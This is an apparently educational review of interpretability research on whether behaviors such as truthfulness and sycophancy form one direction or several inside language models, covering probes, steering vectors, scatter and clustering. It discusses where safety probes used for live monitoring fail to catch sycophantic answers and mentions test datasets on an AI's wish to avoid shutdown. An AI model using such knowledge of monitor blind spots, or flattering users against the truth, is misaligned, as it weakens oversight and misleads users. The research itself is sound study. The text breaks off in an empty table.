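# Testing whether a behavior such as truthfulness is one concept or several inside a language model

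## What it means for a behavior to be one concept inside a model

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and computes with them to produce new text. Researchers look among these numbers for signs of broad behaviors such as truthfulness, honesty, refusal, and sycophancy (siding with a user over the truth). Much of this work assumes that a behavior corresponds to a single direction in the space of those numbers. If it does, one measurement can detect the behavior and one adjustment can change it. But "truthfulness" covers correct sums, correct geography, and sincere opinions, and a model may well use a separate mechanism for each.

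The difference matters if an engineer trains a detector on true and false statements about cities, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and then uses it to catch an assistant that flatters its users. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) give an example of such flattery in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, where a self-described geography professor says that Bishkek is in Germany and the assistant replies that it believes so too. The reply is a false statement about a city, but whether the detector catches it depends on whether it learned to detect falsehood in general or something narrower. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that detectors trained on plain factual statements do little better than guessing on sycophantic answers.

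Companies already run such detectors on live traffic. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, call them a standard tool for real-time monitoring and note that each new model and each new kind of harm requires new labels and a new detector. Detectors are attractive because they need little extra computation, since they reuse numbers that the model computes anyway (*Same Probe, Different Numbers*, 2026). If a behavior is one concept, labels from one convenient subject may cover the others, but if it is several, the detector can miss the behavior in subjects where nobody collected labels. Changes of format can also reduce accuracy, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes detectors that perform poorly on long inputs and on conversations of many turns.

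### The basic terms

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes every token through a stack of layers. After each layer, it has one list of numbers per token, called an activation. An activation in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 numbers, so researchers treat it as a point in a space of 8,192 dimensions. Researchers choose which layer and token to read. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) read layer 15 of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B at the full stop that ends a statement. They chose this because their experiments showed that whether the model later output TRUE or FALSE depended on the activations around that layer and token.

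A direction is a vector of length 1 in this space. Multiplying each number in an activation by the matching number in the direction and adding the products gives a score, which is the activation's position along the direction. With two dimensions instead of thousands, the activation (5, 10) has the score 5 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.8 = 11 along the direction (0.6, 0.8).

To find a direction for a behavior, researchers often start from matched pairs. In Bajwa and Poesio's data, the professor's message stays the same and only the reply changes. The sycophantic reply places Bishkek in Germany, and the candid one places it in Kyrgyzstan. Subtracting the candid activation from the sycophantic one gives a difference vector, which cancels much of what the two share, such as the professor and the topic. Averaging many difference vectors gives the mean difference vector. Wu and Wei built pairs for truth ("Bruce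 Darnell served in United States Army", against the same sentence with the Marine Corps), then made sycophancy pairs from the same facts by having a user state the claim and the assistant agree. Because both sets use the same facts, subject matter cannot explain a difference between their directions.

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors, regardless of their lengths. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and -1 if they point in opposite directions. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), for example, are 45 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.71. In high dimensions, random vectors usually have a cosine near 0. In 8,192 dimensions, its typical size is about 0.01. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* how this weakened an earlier claim that unrelated concepts have perpendicular directions,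 since the directions of random concepts are nearly perpendicular too. But real activations do not fill the space evenly. In Ying and colleagues' work, they vary mostly along fewer than 100 dimensions, and in 100 dimensions cosines of 0.1 occur by chance.

A probe is a simple classifier that takes an activation and returns a score for some label. The probes discussed here are linear, so each amounts to a direction. The mean difference vector can serve as that direction, and logistic regression finds another. Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose two sycophantic replies score 3 and 5 and two candid replies score 1 and 4. The sycophantic reply scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the probe scores negative examples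 above positive ones more often than not.

Near 1 the AUROC flattens out and hides real differences. When the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a simple conversion gets around this:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$$

Here $d'$ is the gap between the two group averages, measured in standard deviations, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of 1 gives an AUROC of 0.76, a gap of 2 gives 0.92, and a gap of 4 gives 0.998. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) use the conversion for this reason in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*.

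Steering means adding a multiple of a vector to a model's activations while it runs. For example, Marks and Tegmark added a truth vector to the activations for false statements, which made the model more likely to label them TRUE.

These tools rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models encode features as directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) separates a weak form, on which some features are approximately directions, from a strong form, on which all or nearly all are. Not all features are directions, since models store the days of the week on a circle. Lee and colleagues argue that the weak form is too loose to test until someone names the model, the layer, the dataset and the exact feature. Their best example of why the exact feature matters is a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes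 for black versus white stones reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while probes for "my stone" versus "your stone" reached 99 percent. The model encoded the board in a form that linear probes could read, but not under the labels a human would try first, and "truthful" or "sycophantic" could also fail to match the features a model encodes.

### Four senses of "one concept"

A subdomain is one part of what a behavior's name covers, such as arithmetic truth within truthfulness or flattery within sycophancy. A behavior with several subdomains can be one concept in at least four senses.

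- Common classifier: one direction separates examples with the behavior from examples without it in every subdomain. The usual test is a pooled probe, which learns from several subdomains together.
- Transfer: a probe trained on one subdomain works on another that it never saw.
- Common steering: adding one vector changes the behavior in every subdomain.
- Single cause: one internal variable produces the behavior wherever it occurs.

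Researchers have often treated different meanings of "one concept" as the same. An influential definition by Park and colleagues, which Lee and colleagues discuss at length, has three parts: all matched pairs for a concept share a subspace (the set of all combinations of some directions), a linear probe can measure the concept, and a steering vector can change it. Park and colleagues proved that the three parts fit together under a suitable notion of angle, but the proof covers only the model's last layer, and most probing and steering happens in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues prefer to separate two claims: that information is present in the activations, which a probe can show, and that the model uses it for its output, which takes an intervention to show.

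If a probe from one subdomain transfers to all the rest, its direction is a common classifier. But a common classifier can exist even when probes from single subdomains don't transfer. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, each of which fluctuates with a standard deviation of 1. Among city statements, the first number is 4 units higher for false statements than for true ones, and the second is unrelated to truth. Among replies to users, the second number is 4 units higher for sycophantic replies, and the first is unrelated to sycophancy. A probe trained on cities uses the first number, so it has an AUROC of 0.998 on cities and 0.5 on sycophancy. The sum of the two numbers has an AUROC of 0.98 on both subdomains. Anyone who saw only that figure would think the sum was a general dishonesty detector, when it only combines two unrelated signals. On a third subdomain with its own signal,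 the sum would do no better than chance, and fixing that would require labels from that subdomain. Ying and colleagues saw the same pattern in a real model, where a pooled probe detects the sycophantic lies that factual probes miss.

A single direction covers separate signals less well as the number of subdomains grows. With 16 perpendicular signals, each with a gap of 4, the best single direction has a gap of only 4/√16 = 1 in each subdomain, and its AUROC falls to 0.76. So a pooled probe whose AUROC stays near 1 across many varied subdomains is better evidence of a shared signal than one that covers only two, unless the separate signals are very strong.

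How well a direction classifies examples also doesn't reliably predict how well it steers a model. Sadeghi and Becker built a series of directions ranging from the mean difference vector to a classifier that corrects for how much examples vary within each group. They tested each direction as both a classifier and a steering vector in three models, using steering strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. The best classifiers reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference vector. But on truthfulness, the best classifier moved the model's answers only 21 to 64 percent as far as the mean difference vector did. On sentiment, their other main concept, the two steered about equally well. A classifier works better when it avoids directions along which examples vary for irrelevant reasons, but a steering vector doesn't have to avoid them, because its job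 is to reproduce the difference between the groups.

This pattern doesn't always hold. Bajwa and Poesio found the same split for deception and for awareness of high stakes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the opposite for sycophancy, a result they attribute partly to their data. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studies conflicts between instructions, such as JSON versus plain text. In that study, a variant of the mean difference gave the cleanest separation but steered badly, with a top score of 0.156, while the average of four probes, one per conflict, reached 0.530.

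A method can also transfer between domains that don't share the features that steer the model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) examines how models link a thing to the broader category it belongs to. Maps trained on one domain kept fairly high accuracy in many others, but the features that changed the model's predictions lay in subspaces specific to each domain.

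A single cause is the hardest of the four to establish, and common steering does not establish it. Marks and Tegmark asked a model to label "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as TRUE or FALSE, then replaced its activations one at a time with those from the same prompt about Toronto. Three groups of activations affected the answer. One probably encodes the city, one sits at the end of the statement, and one already encodes the answer word. Steering that last group should change the verdict on any statement, whether the model reached it by recalling geography or by doing arithmetic. One vector would then steer every subdomain, even though there could still be many causes upstream.

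### The uniformity requirement

Philosophers arrived at a version of this problem by asking when a model has beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose that an internal state is belief-like to the degree that it meets four requirements: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Uniformity requires that "the representation of truth be consistent across different domains", and that the same decoding schema work in all of them. If a model stored truth along one axis but flipped the sign for some subjects, they would count this as two schemas, presumably because nobody could interpret a score on that axis without first knowing the subject.

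Researchers can train and check a truth probe only on questions with settled answers, such as the locations of cities or the relative size of numbers. They want to use it on questions without settled answers, for example to learn what a model believes about the traits that predict job performance. That is justified only if the model represents truth the same way for both kinds of question.

Uniformity is closer to transfer between subjects than to having one classifier that fits them all, because a probe trained on labels from every subject may still fail on a new one. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) also treats uniformity as a form of generalization: a probe trained on ecological statements should do about as well on geographical ones. Whether the model acts on the representation is a separate question, which Herrmann and Levinstein discuss under "use".

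Herrmann and Levinstein also treat uniformity as a matter of degree, ranging from a single direction that encodes truth for every sentence to no consistent direction even within a very narrow subject. They expect real models to fall in between, and they allow that a model without a single belief-like representation could still track truth piecemeal and have beliefs in some sense. A more elaborate method could also recover uniformity. For example, if the truth of compound sentences is represented at later layers than the truth of simple ones, researchers could use a theory of which layer to read for each kind of sentence. Herrmann and Levinstein deny that this weakens the requirement, but it does mean that a failed transfer test counts against uniformity only relative to the probes tried.

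### A simple model of shared and separate parts

A small piece of algebra makes these distinctions easier to handle. It is this reference's own illustration, not a published result. Write the difference vector of example $i$ in subdomain $k$ as

$$d = s + c_k + e_i$$

where $s$ is a part that all subdomains share, $c_k$ is a part specific to subdomain $k$, and $e_i$ is noise peculiar to the example. Assume that these parts are roughly perpendicular to one another, as unrelated vectors in high dimensions tend to be, and let $S$, $C$ and $E$ stand for their squared lengths. Four common measurements then pick up different things:

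- Scatter, the departure of single difference vectors from a common direction, measures $C + E$ against $S$.
- Clusters measure $C$ against $E$: whether examples from one subdomain sit visibly closer to each other than to the rest.
- Rank, the number of independent directions among the subdomains' mean difference vectors, is 1 if every $c_k$ is zero and equals the number of subdomains if none is.
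- Transfer measures $S$ against $C$: a mean-difference probe from one subdomain keeps a fraction $S/(S+C)$ of its gap on another.

If $S = 1$, $C = 1$ and $E = 6$, two difference vectors have a cosine of 2/8, or 0.25, when they come from the same subdomain and 1/8, or about 0.13, when they come from different ones. Noise lowers these cosines, making the behavior look more fragmented than it is. Averaging enough examples to remove the noise gives the mean difference vectors of two subdomains a cosine of 0.5. A probe with a gap of 4 standard deviations in the subdomain it was trained on then has a gap of 2 in the other, if scores vary equally in both, and its AUROC falls only from 0.998 to 0.92. The AUROC would drop to 0.6 if the shared fraction $S/(S+C)$ were about 9 percent.

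Each measurement can mislead on its own. Noise produces wide scatter even when a behavior has no specific parts. You can't tell from rank whether $s$ exists, because ten subdomains with ten different $c_k$ have rank 10 whether the shared part is long or missing. In the two-number example above, a pooled probe succeeded even though $S = 0$. Averaging over many subdomains helps expose $s$ because the specific parts partly cancel, leaving a remainder whose squared length is $C$ divided by the number of subdomains. That may be why the averaged probe steered well in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, although the paper does not test this explanation.

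The weakest assumption is that the parts are perpendicular. If the specific parts of two subdomains point in opposite directions, the cosine between their mean difference vectors becomes $(S - C)/(S + C)$. When $C$ exceeds $S$, the cosine is negative and the transferred probe ranks examples backwards, as can happen between plain statements and their negations. The equation also describes only what is present in the activations. A model could act on $s$, on the $c_k$, or on neither, and testing this requires a separate steering experiment with each.

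## Scatter among the difference vectors of 36 behaviors

Scatter is the easiest of these to measure, because it needs only matched pairs for one behavior and no subdomain labels. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues measured it for 36 behaviors in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) to find out why steering works on some and fails on others. Joschka Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (online February 2026), gives a fuller account of the same experiments.

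In an earlier paper, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) steered Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat and Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 datasets, nearly all of which cover one behavior each. The two models differ in size, architecture and training data, but mostly the same behaviors were easy to steer in both, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability depends mostly on the dataset and not on the model. Some behaviors barely responded to steering, perhaps because the datasets were too small or too poor, or because the model did not represent the behavior linearly. Tan and colleagues also suggested that such a behavior might be "multiple separate behaviours within the model's ontology", which would make it a divided concept.

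### How Braun and colleagues measured scatter and steering

Each of the 36 datasets has 1,000 multiple-choice questions about one attitude or habit of an AI assistant, from an interest in science to a desire to avoid being shut down. A question about short-sightedness offers the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, and choosing the 10 dollars matches the behavior. To make a matched pair, Braun and colleagues made two copies of a question, then added the letter of the matching answer to one and the letter of the other answer to the second. Some datasets use "Yes" and "No" instead of letters. They ran both copies through Llama 2 7B Chat, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, and read the activation at the added answer after layer 13.

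The steering vector is the mean difference vector over 250 such pairs:

$$v = \frac{1}{250}\sum_{i=1}^{250} d_i, \qquad d_i = a_i^{+} - a_i^{-}$$

Here $a_i^{+}$ is the activation for the matching answer to question $i$, and $a_i^{-}$ is the activation for the other answer. There are enough pairs to give a stable result. In Braun's thesis, vectors from 150 random pairs have a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs for most behaviors.

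To test a vector, Braun and colleagues added it to the model's activations at layer 13 while the model answered 500 other questions. They scored each answer by subtracting the logit of the other answer from the logit of the matching answer. Logits are the raw values a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. The steering effect is the change in the score when the vector is added. An effect of 1 multiplies the odds of the matching answer by about 2.7. If the effect is negative, steering made the matching answer less likely relative to the other one, and they call the example anti-steerable, though the model may still pick the same answer as before. They also used a summary measure from Tan and colleagues called steerability, which is the slope of the average score as the multiple of the vector rises from -1.5 to 1.5.

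They measured scatter as the mean cosine between each difference vector and the steering vector:

$$\bar{c} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(d_i, v)$$

Lower values mean more scatter. Even unrelated difference vectors would give a value slightly above zero, because each vector is part of the mean. For 250 unrelated vectors of equal length, $\bar{c}$ would be about $1/\sqrt{250}$, or 0.06.

Their separation index is $d'$, the gap between the two groups in standard deviations, taken here along the steering vector:

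$$d' = \frac{|\mu_{+} - \mu_{-}|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_{+}^2 + \sigma_{-}^2)}}$$

Scatter does not determine $d'$. Suppose that half the difference vectors are (1, 10) and the other half are (1, -10). Their mean is (1, 0), and each vector has a cosine of only 0.10 with that mean. The first coordinate still perfectly separates activations with the behavior from those without it, if nothing else affects that coordinate. If instead every difference vector is exactly (1, 0), but the topic of the question shifts both members of a pair along the first coordinate with a standard deviation of 5, the mean cosine is 1 and $d'$ is only 0.2.

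### Results

On average, steering moved the model toward the matching answer, but it moved about a third of the test examples the wrong way. That share ranged from 3 to 50 percent by dataset. For the six most steerable behaviors, the average effect was between 2.12 and 3.15 depending on the prompt format, which multiplies the odds of the matching answer by roughly 8 to 23. For the six least steerable, about half the examples moved the wrong way, and in some formats the average effect was negative.

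In Braun's thesis, behaviors with less scatter tended to have larger average effects and a smaller share of anti-steerable examples, as did behaviors with a higher $d'$. Both measures have statistically significant rank correlations with these two outcomes and with steerability rank. The two measures also correlate with each other, though they don't have to.

In the thesis, single difference vectors are about twice as long as their mean for the most steerable behaviors, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all difference vectors for a behavior had the same length, their average cosine with the mean vector would be the mean vector's length divided by that length, so these ratios correspond to average cosines of about 0.5 and below 0.25. Even for the most steerable behaviors, about three quarters of the squared length of a typical difference vector therefore lies outside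 the common direction.

Scattered behaviors may respond less to steering partly because their mean vectors are shorter. Single difference vectors have similar lengths across the datasets, so the more they disagree in direction, the more they cancel when averaged. Braun and colleagues added the mean without rescaling it, which gave scattered behaviors a smaller push. That would explain a smaller effect, but not why more examples move the wrong way, since that depends mainly on the direction of the push.

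The thesis also measures separation along two directions built for classification, one from logistic regression and one from linear discriminant analysis, which corrects for the spread within each group. Along both, the groups overlap little, even for behaviors that steer poorly. But Braun fitted the classifiers to 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each, then measured separation on the same activations. With more dimensions than points, a linear classifier can almost always separate two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Held-out examples would be needed to tell whether the separation is real, which would suggest that the model represents these behaviors linearly and that the mean difference vector misses the right direction.

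### Seven prompt formats

Braun and colleagues tried seven formats, one of which is the bare question with an answer letter. The other six add an instruction to show or avoid the behavior, five worked examples, or both, with or without the answer letter. For the same questions, vectors from different formats had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Sampling noise doesn't explain the low values, because vectors from repeated samples of a few hundred pairs in a single format had cosines above 0.99.

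Despite these differences in direction, no format steered clearly better than the rest. Behaviors that were easy to steer with one format were usually easy to steer with the others, and in the thesis the correlation across datasets was above 0.8 for many pairs of formats. The agreement was much weaker on individual questions, where vectors from the format with five worked examples had negative correlations with many of the others. Two formats can therefore work equally well on average while steering the model on different questions.

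Braun interprets the vectors as different linear approximations of one underlying representation, but they could also act on several separate features that all influence the answer. Activations mostly vary along a few dimensions, so a cosine of 0.07 could arise by chance. Under either interpretation, if a change of format alone can make the cosine this low, a low cosine between the mean difference vectors of two subdomains is weak evidence of two concepts unless both sets of prompts have the same format.

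Low scatter can also be misleading. Difference vectors agreed much more closely in the formats with an instruction or worked examples. With an instruction and no answer letter, vectors built from only ten pairs agreed at cosines above 0.95 for most behaviors, but steering was no more reliable. A likely reason is that every pair in a dataset contains the same two instructions, one encouraging the behavior and one discouraging it. All the difference vectors therefore share whatever distinguishes those two texts, even if it has little to do with how the model answers. However, Braun tested every vector on bare questions, which may favor vectors built from bare questions.

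### Noise and division give the same scatter

Braun and colleagues conclude that steering is unreliable when a coherent direction doesn't represent the behavior. High scatter fits that explanation, but it also fits a single coherent direction under a lot of noise. The simple model of shared and separate parts, $d = s + c_k + e_i$, shows why. With many subdomains the specific parts $c_k$ cancel in the overall mean, which leaves the shared part $s$, so the mean cosine is

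$$\bar{c} = \sqrt{\frac{S}{S + C + E}}$$

If $S = 1$, $C = 1$ and $E = 2$, the behavior is divided, since each subdomain adds a part of its own that is as long as the shared part. The mean cosine is $\sqrt{1/4} = 0.5$. If $S = 1$, $C = 0$ and $E = 3$, the behavior is a single concept with noisier examples, but the mean cosine is still 0.5. Braun's most steerable behaviors have roughly this mean cosine, so even their scatter is compatible with either account.

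The cosine between the subdomains' average difference vectors distinguishes the two cases. With enough examples to average out the noise, this cosine, $S/(S + C)$, is 0.5 for the divided behavior and 1 for the noisy one.

With few examples, leftover noise can make an undivided behavior look slightly divided. At 25 examples per subdomain, the cosine between subdomains for the noisy behavior falls from 1 to 0.89. Comparing two samples of 25 from the same subdomain provides a baseline. For the noisy behavior, this baseline is also 0.89, so the subdomains differ no more than two samples of one subdomain do. For the divided behavior, the cosine is 0.96 within a subdomain and 0.48 between subdomains. Braun's datasets have no subdomain labels, so someone would have to sort the questions before running this test, either by hand or with a grouping algorithm such as k-means.

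Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, showed in a simulation that noise can produce the whole range of scatter even when there is only one concept. They built artificial activations from one true direction plus a random selection of other features, with 400 pairs in each of 6,000 runs. They varied the gap between positive and negative examples along the true direction, the number of other features active at once, and how much the features overlapped. Scatter closely tracked how well the mean difference vector recovered the true direction, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation was about the same when only the gap and the random seed varied, so high scatter in these data meant a weak signal. No run had a divided concept, so the simulation can't show which explanation holds for real behaviors.

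Bhattarai and Alhanai also estimated how many dimensions the difference vectors of real models fill. If the division of a behavior into several concepts were the main obstacle to steering, one might expect behaviors whose vectors fill more dimensions to steer worse. The relationship was weak, and it was negative for datasets about personality and attitudes but positive for those about truthfulness and safety. This is only slight evidence against division, because the estimate relies on distances between neighboring points and could therefore be the same for ten tight clusters as for one.

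The distinction has practical consequences. A noisy behavior calls for cleaner or more numerous pairs, while a divided one may need several vectors.

### The answer letter as a source of scatter

One known source of noise in these datasets is the answer letter. The two members of a matched pair differ in the behavior, but one also ends in A and the other in B, and the researchers read the activation at that letter. Each difference vector therefore also includes the difference between how the model represents A and how it represents B.

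If the answer matching the behavior were always B, the letter would become part of the steering vector. Tan and colleagues prevented this by randomizing which letter goes with the behavior, so that A and B each match it equally often. The letter also varies in Braun's material. The thesis includes two sample questions about accepting a change of goals, and the answer that accepts the change is A in one and B in the other. Balancing the letters removes their effect from the mean but not from the single difference vectors. The letter's contribution points one way in half of those vectors and the opposite way in the rest, which adds scatter unrelated to the behavior.

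Let $t$ be the letter part and $T$ its squared length, so that a difference vector is $s + t + e_i$ or $s - t + e_i$. With $S = 1$, $T = 1$ and $E = 2$, the mean cosine is once more 0.5. Here is how the three cases compare when each letter matches the behavior equally often in every subdomain:

| Case | Mean cosine | Cosine between subdomain averages | Cosine between averages for A and for B |
|---|---|---|---|
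| Divided concept ($S=1$, $C=1$, $E=2$) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| One concept, noisy examples ($S=1$, $E=3$) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| One concept, varying letter ($S=1$, $T=1$, $E=2$) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

In the last case, someone who grouped the examples without checking the letters could find two perpendicular directions and report two concepts. Comparing subdomains is reliable only if the letters are balanced within each one. If the matching answer is A for 75 percent of the examples in one subdomain and 25 percent in the other, half the letter part remains in each average, with opposite signs. The cosine between the averages then falls from 1 to 0.6, even though there is only one concept.

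Tan and colleagues found that the answer format also affects how well steering works. Although they had balanced the options, steering was stronger toward B for one behavior and toward A for another. The answer letter and the choice between Yes and No explained much of the variation in steerability between examples in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others. For several behaviors that steer poorly, including short-sightedness about rewards, the examples fall into two groups that respond differently, and in some datasets one group moves the wrong way. These groups could correspond to two concepts or to the two answer letters.

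Braun's thesis treats the letter effect as one case of a general problem, that difference vectors point in different directions. That's reasonable if the only aim is to predict whether steering will work, but counting concepts requires knowing how much of the scatter comes from the letter, and the thesis doesn't separate this out. If the letter component of the difference vectors has about the same length in every dataset, a behavior with a weak signal will show more scatter than one with a strong signal, even if each behavior is a single concept.

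### Newer models and remaining limits

Braun and colleagues used one model from 2023, one layer and one way of building steering vectors. Bhattarai and Alhanai largely removed the first two limits by testing the same scatter measure on 38 datasets, across the layers of six newer models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The correlation between mean cosine and steerability ranged from 0.63 to 0.82 across the models, with each layer of each dataset counted as a separate observation. After correcting for differences between layers, the range was 0.57 to 0.78.

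A related measure, the squared length of the mean difference vector divided by the total variance within the two groups, did slightly better overall. Its correlations with steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82. On the datasets about personality and attitudes, this ratio predicted steerability better than the squared length alone in five of the six models. So the shorter length of some steering vectors probably doesn't explain the whole relationship.

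Most of Braun's 36 behaviors are political, religious or moral views, personality traits, and attitudes an AI might have toward its own goals and power. None is truthfulness, sycophancy or refusal. Bhattarai and Alhanai included five truthfulness datasets from Ying and colleagues, for which the correlations were 0.73 to 0.82. They analyzed each kind of truth separately, so their figures describe scatter within each kind, not whether the five kinds share a direction.

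All three groups used multiple-choice questions and scored the model by the logits of its answer options. The letter problem therefore also applies to the newer models, for which Bhattarai and Alhanai assigned A and B at random. Earlier studies found that such scores generally agree with what models write in free text, but none of the three groups measured scatter in free text, where no answer letter would add to it. The evidence is also correlational. A clear internal representation of a behavior could cause both low scatter and good steering, and Braun notes that researchers can't yet test this by identifying the true representation in a real model and varying it.

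## Clusters among the questions of TruthfulQA

Difference vectors can be equally scattered whether a concept is divided or just noisy, but vectors from the same subdomain should be closer together only if the concept is divided. In the model $d = s + c_k + e_i$, the average squared distance between two difference vectors is $2E$ within a subdomain and $2E + 2C$ across subdomains, or 4 and 6 if $C = 1$ and $E = 2$. A clustering algorithm might therefore recover the subdomains from unlabeled questions.

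Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Activation Steering*, tried this on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that can lead a model to repeat common misconceptions. They aimed to steer better with several vectors than with one, and they succeeded. It is much less clear whether their clusters are separate concepts of truth.

### How k-means forms groups

Their grouping algorithm was k-means, which needs the number of groups, $k$, in advance.

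1. Place $k$ centers, for example on $k$ random data points.
2. Assign every point to its nearest center.
3. Move each center to the average of its points.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no point changes group.

Take the points 1, 2, 9 and 10 on a line, with $k = 2$ and starting centers at 1 and 2. The first round puts 1 in a group of its own, and the other center moves to 7, the average of 2, 9 and 10. Now 2 is closer to the center at 1, so it switches groups. The centers move to 1.5 and 9.5, and the algorithm stops.

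No round can increase the total squared distance from the points to their centers. But the algorithm can get stuck in a poor grouping, so people usually run it from several starting positions and keep the result with the smallest total.

### Adaptive Activation Steering

TruthfulQA comes with about three true and four false answers per question. Wang, Chen and colleagues ran each question with each of its answers through LLaMA-7B, a Meta model from 2023. They read the activations of its attention heads at the last token. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens, and each one produces its own short list of numbers. For each question $q$, they subtracted the average for the false answers from the average for the true ones:

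$$d_q = \bar{a}_q^{\,\text{true}} - \bar{a}_q^{\,\text{false}}$$

They then ran k-means on these difference vectors, with three clusters when they trained on half of the questions and two when they trained on only 40. Within each cluster, they trained a probe for every attention head to tell true answers from false ones, and kept the 24 heads with the most accurate probes. They used the direction of each of these probes as the steering vector for its head.

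For every new question, the method adds the vectors of all the clusters, each on its own 24 heads, instead of sorting the question into one cluster. In the full version, the strength with which each vector is added depends on the probe, which gives the current activation a truthfulness score $p$ between 0 and 1. With the paper's settings for three clusters, the strength is $12(1 - p)$, so it is 1.2 for an activation that scores 0.9 and 9.6 for one that scores 0.2. A cluster's vector can therefore still be added more strongly for some questions than for others.

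A language model graded the answers for truth and for informativeness. The main score multiplies the two shares:

| Steering of LLaMA-7B | True answers (%) | True × informative (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 23.1 |
| Single vector, fixed strength | 29.3 | 27.6 |
| Single vector, strength set by probe | 31.3 | 29.7 |
| Clusters, fixed strength | 54.0 | 40.4 |
| Clusters, strength set by probe | 58.0 | 42.3 |

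Most of the gain comes from the clusters. However, informativeness (the last column divided by the one before it) fell from about 96 percent without steering to about 75 percent with clusters at fixed strength. Some of the extra "true" answers are probably replies such as "I have no comment", which such graders count as true. Human checkers also found a smaller improvement for the full method, from 23 percent true to 48 percent instead of 58.

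Wang, Chen and colleagues don't list the questions in each cluster. They plot the difference vectors from six of the benchmark's 38 categories using t-SNE, an algorithm that draws high-dimensional points in two dimensions while trying to keep close neighbors together. Two categories about confusing one thing with another lie near each other, while logical falsehoods and indexical errors (questions that depend on who is asking, where or when) form other patterns. The plot shows categories that people assigned, so we can't use it to check whether k-means found the same groups.

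The questions in different categories also differ in form. "Is every cat a cat?" is a yes-or-no question, while "What time is it right now?" can't be answered with the information available to the model. In the confusion questions, the answer is the name of a person or place described in the question. If the vectors depended on the form of the question, the same plot could appear even if truth had only one direction.

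### Matching clusters between two classes

In *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) instead run k-means separately on two sets of activations, such as those for toxic and neutral text. This avoids the need for matched pairs of texts, but someone has to decide which toxic cluster belongs with which neutral one.

They match toxic clusters to neutral ones by optimal transport, which finds the way to move one distribution onto another with the least total movement. Movement is measured here as the squared distance between cluster centers, multiplied by the mass moved. Suppose the toxic clusters have centers (0, 0) and (10, 0), the neutral ones have centers (0, 4) and (10, -4), and all four are the same size. The squared distance from each toxic cluster to the nearer neutral one is 16, and to the farther one it is 116. Optimal transport therefore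 moves the left toxic cluster up by 4 and the right one down by 4. The mean difference vector is (0, 0), so steering with it would do nothing.

In practice, Abdullaev and colleagues use a softened plan that can split a cluster between several partners. When the model runs, they steer each activation $x$ with a blend of the local shifts:

$$\hat{v}(x) = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}(x)\,(b_j - a_i), \qquad w_{ij}(x) \propto P_{ij}\, e^{-\|x - a_i\|^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

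$a_i$ and $b_j$ are the centers of the toxic and neutral clusters, $P_{ij}$ is the amount the plan moves from $i$ to $j$, and $\sigma$ controls how quickly a cluster's influence fades with distance. The weights sum to 1. An activation near (0, 0) moves up, one near (10, 0) moves down, and one halfway between them does not move.

With one cluster per class, this reduces to adding the mean difference vector. To see when that is the best choice, suppose each class follows a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve in many dimensions, with means $m_1$ and $m_2$. The cheapest way to move the first onto the second is

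$$T(x) = m_2 + A(x - m_1)$$

where the matrix $A$ reshapes the first cloud to match the spread of the second. If the two clouds already have the same spread in every direction, $A$ changes nothing and the formula becomes $T(x) = x + (m_2 - m_1)$. Every activation then moves by the mean difference vector. In one dimension, if both classes have a standard deviation of 1 and their means are 0 and 4, every point moves by 4. If the second class has a standard deviation of 2 instead, the point at -1 should move by 3 and the point at 1 should move by 5, so a single vector is right only on average.

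This works even if the clouds aren't Gaussian. Suppose the toxic activations form three clumps, one per topic, and the neutral activations form the same three clumps, displaced by a single vector. Adding that vector everywhere is still the optimal way to move one set onto the other. Finding clusters inside each class is therefore compatible with a single direction for toxicity. Evidence that toxicity is several concepts would have to come from shifts that differ between clumps.

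To test the method on toxicity, Abdullaev and colleagues used 1,000 prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations. They steered one layer after another, recomputing the clusters each time. A small classifier and Llama 3 8B graded the output. They compared the method with Linear-AcT, which learns to scale activations as well as shift them.

| Model | Grader | Unsteered (% toxic) | Linear-AcT (% toxic) | Clusters (% toxic) |
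|---|---|---|---|---|
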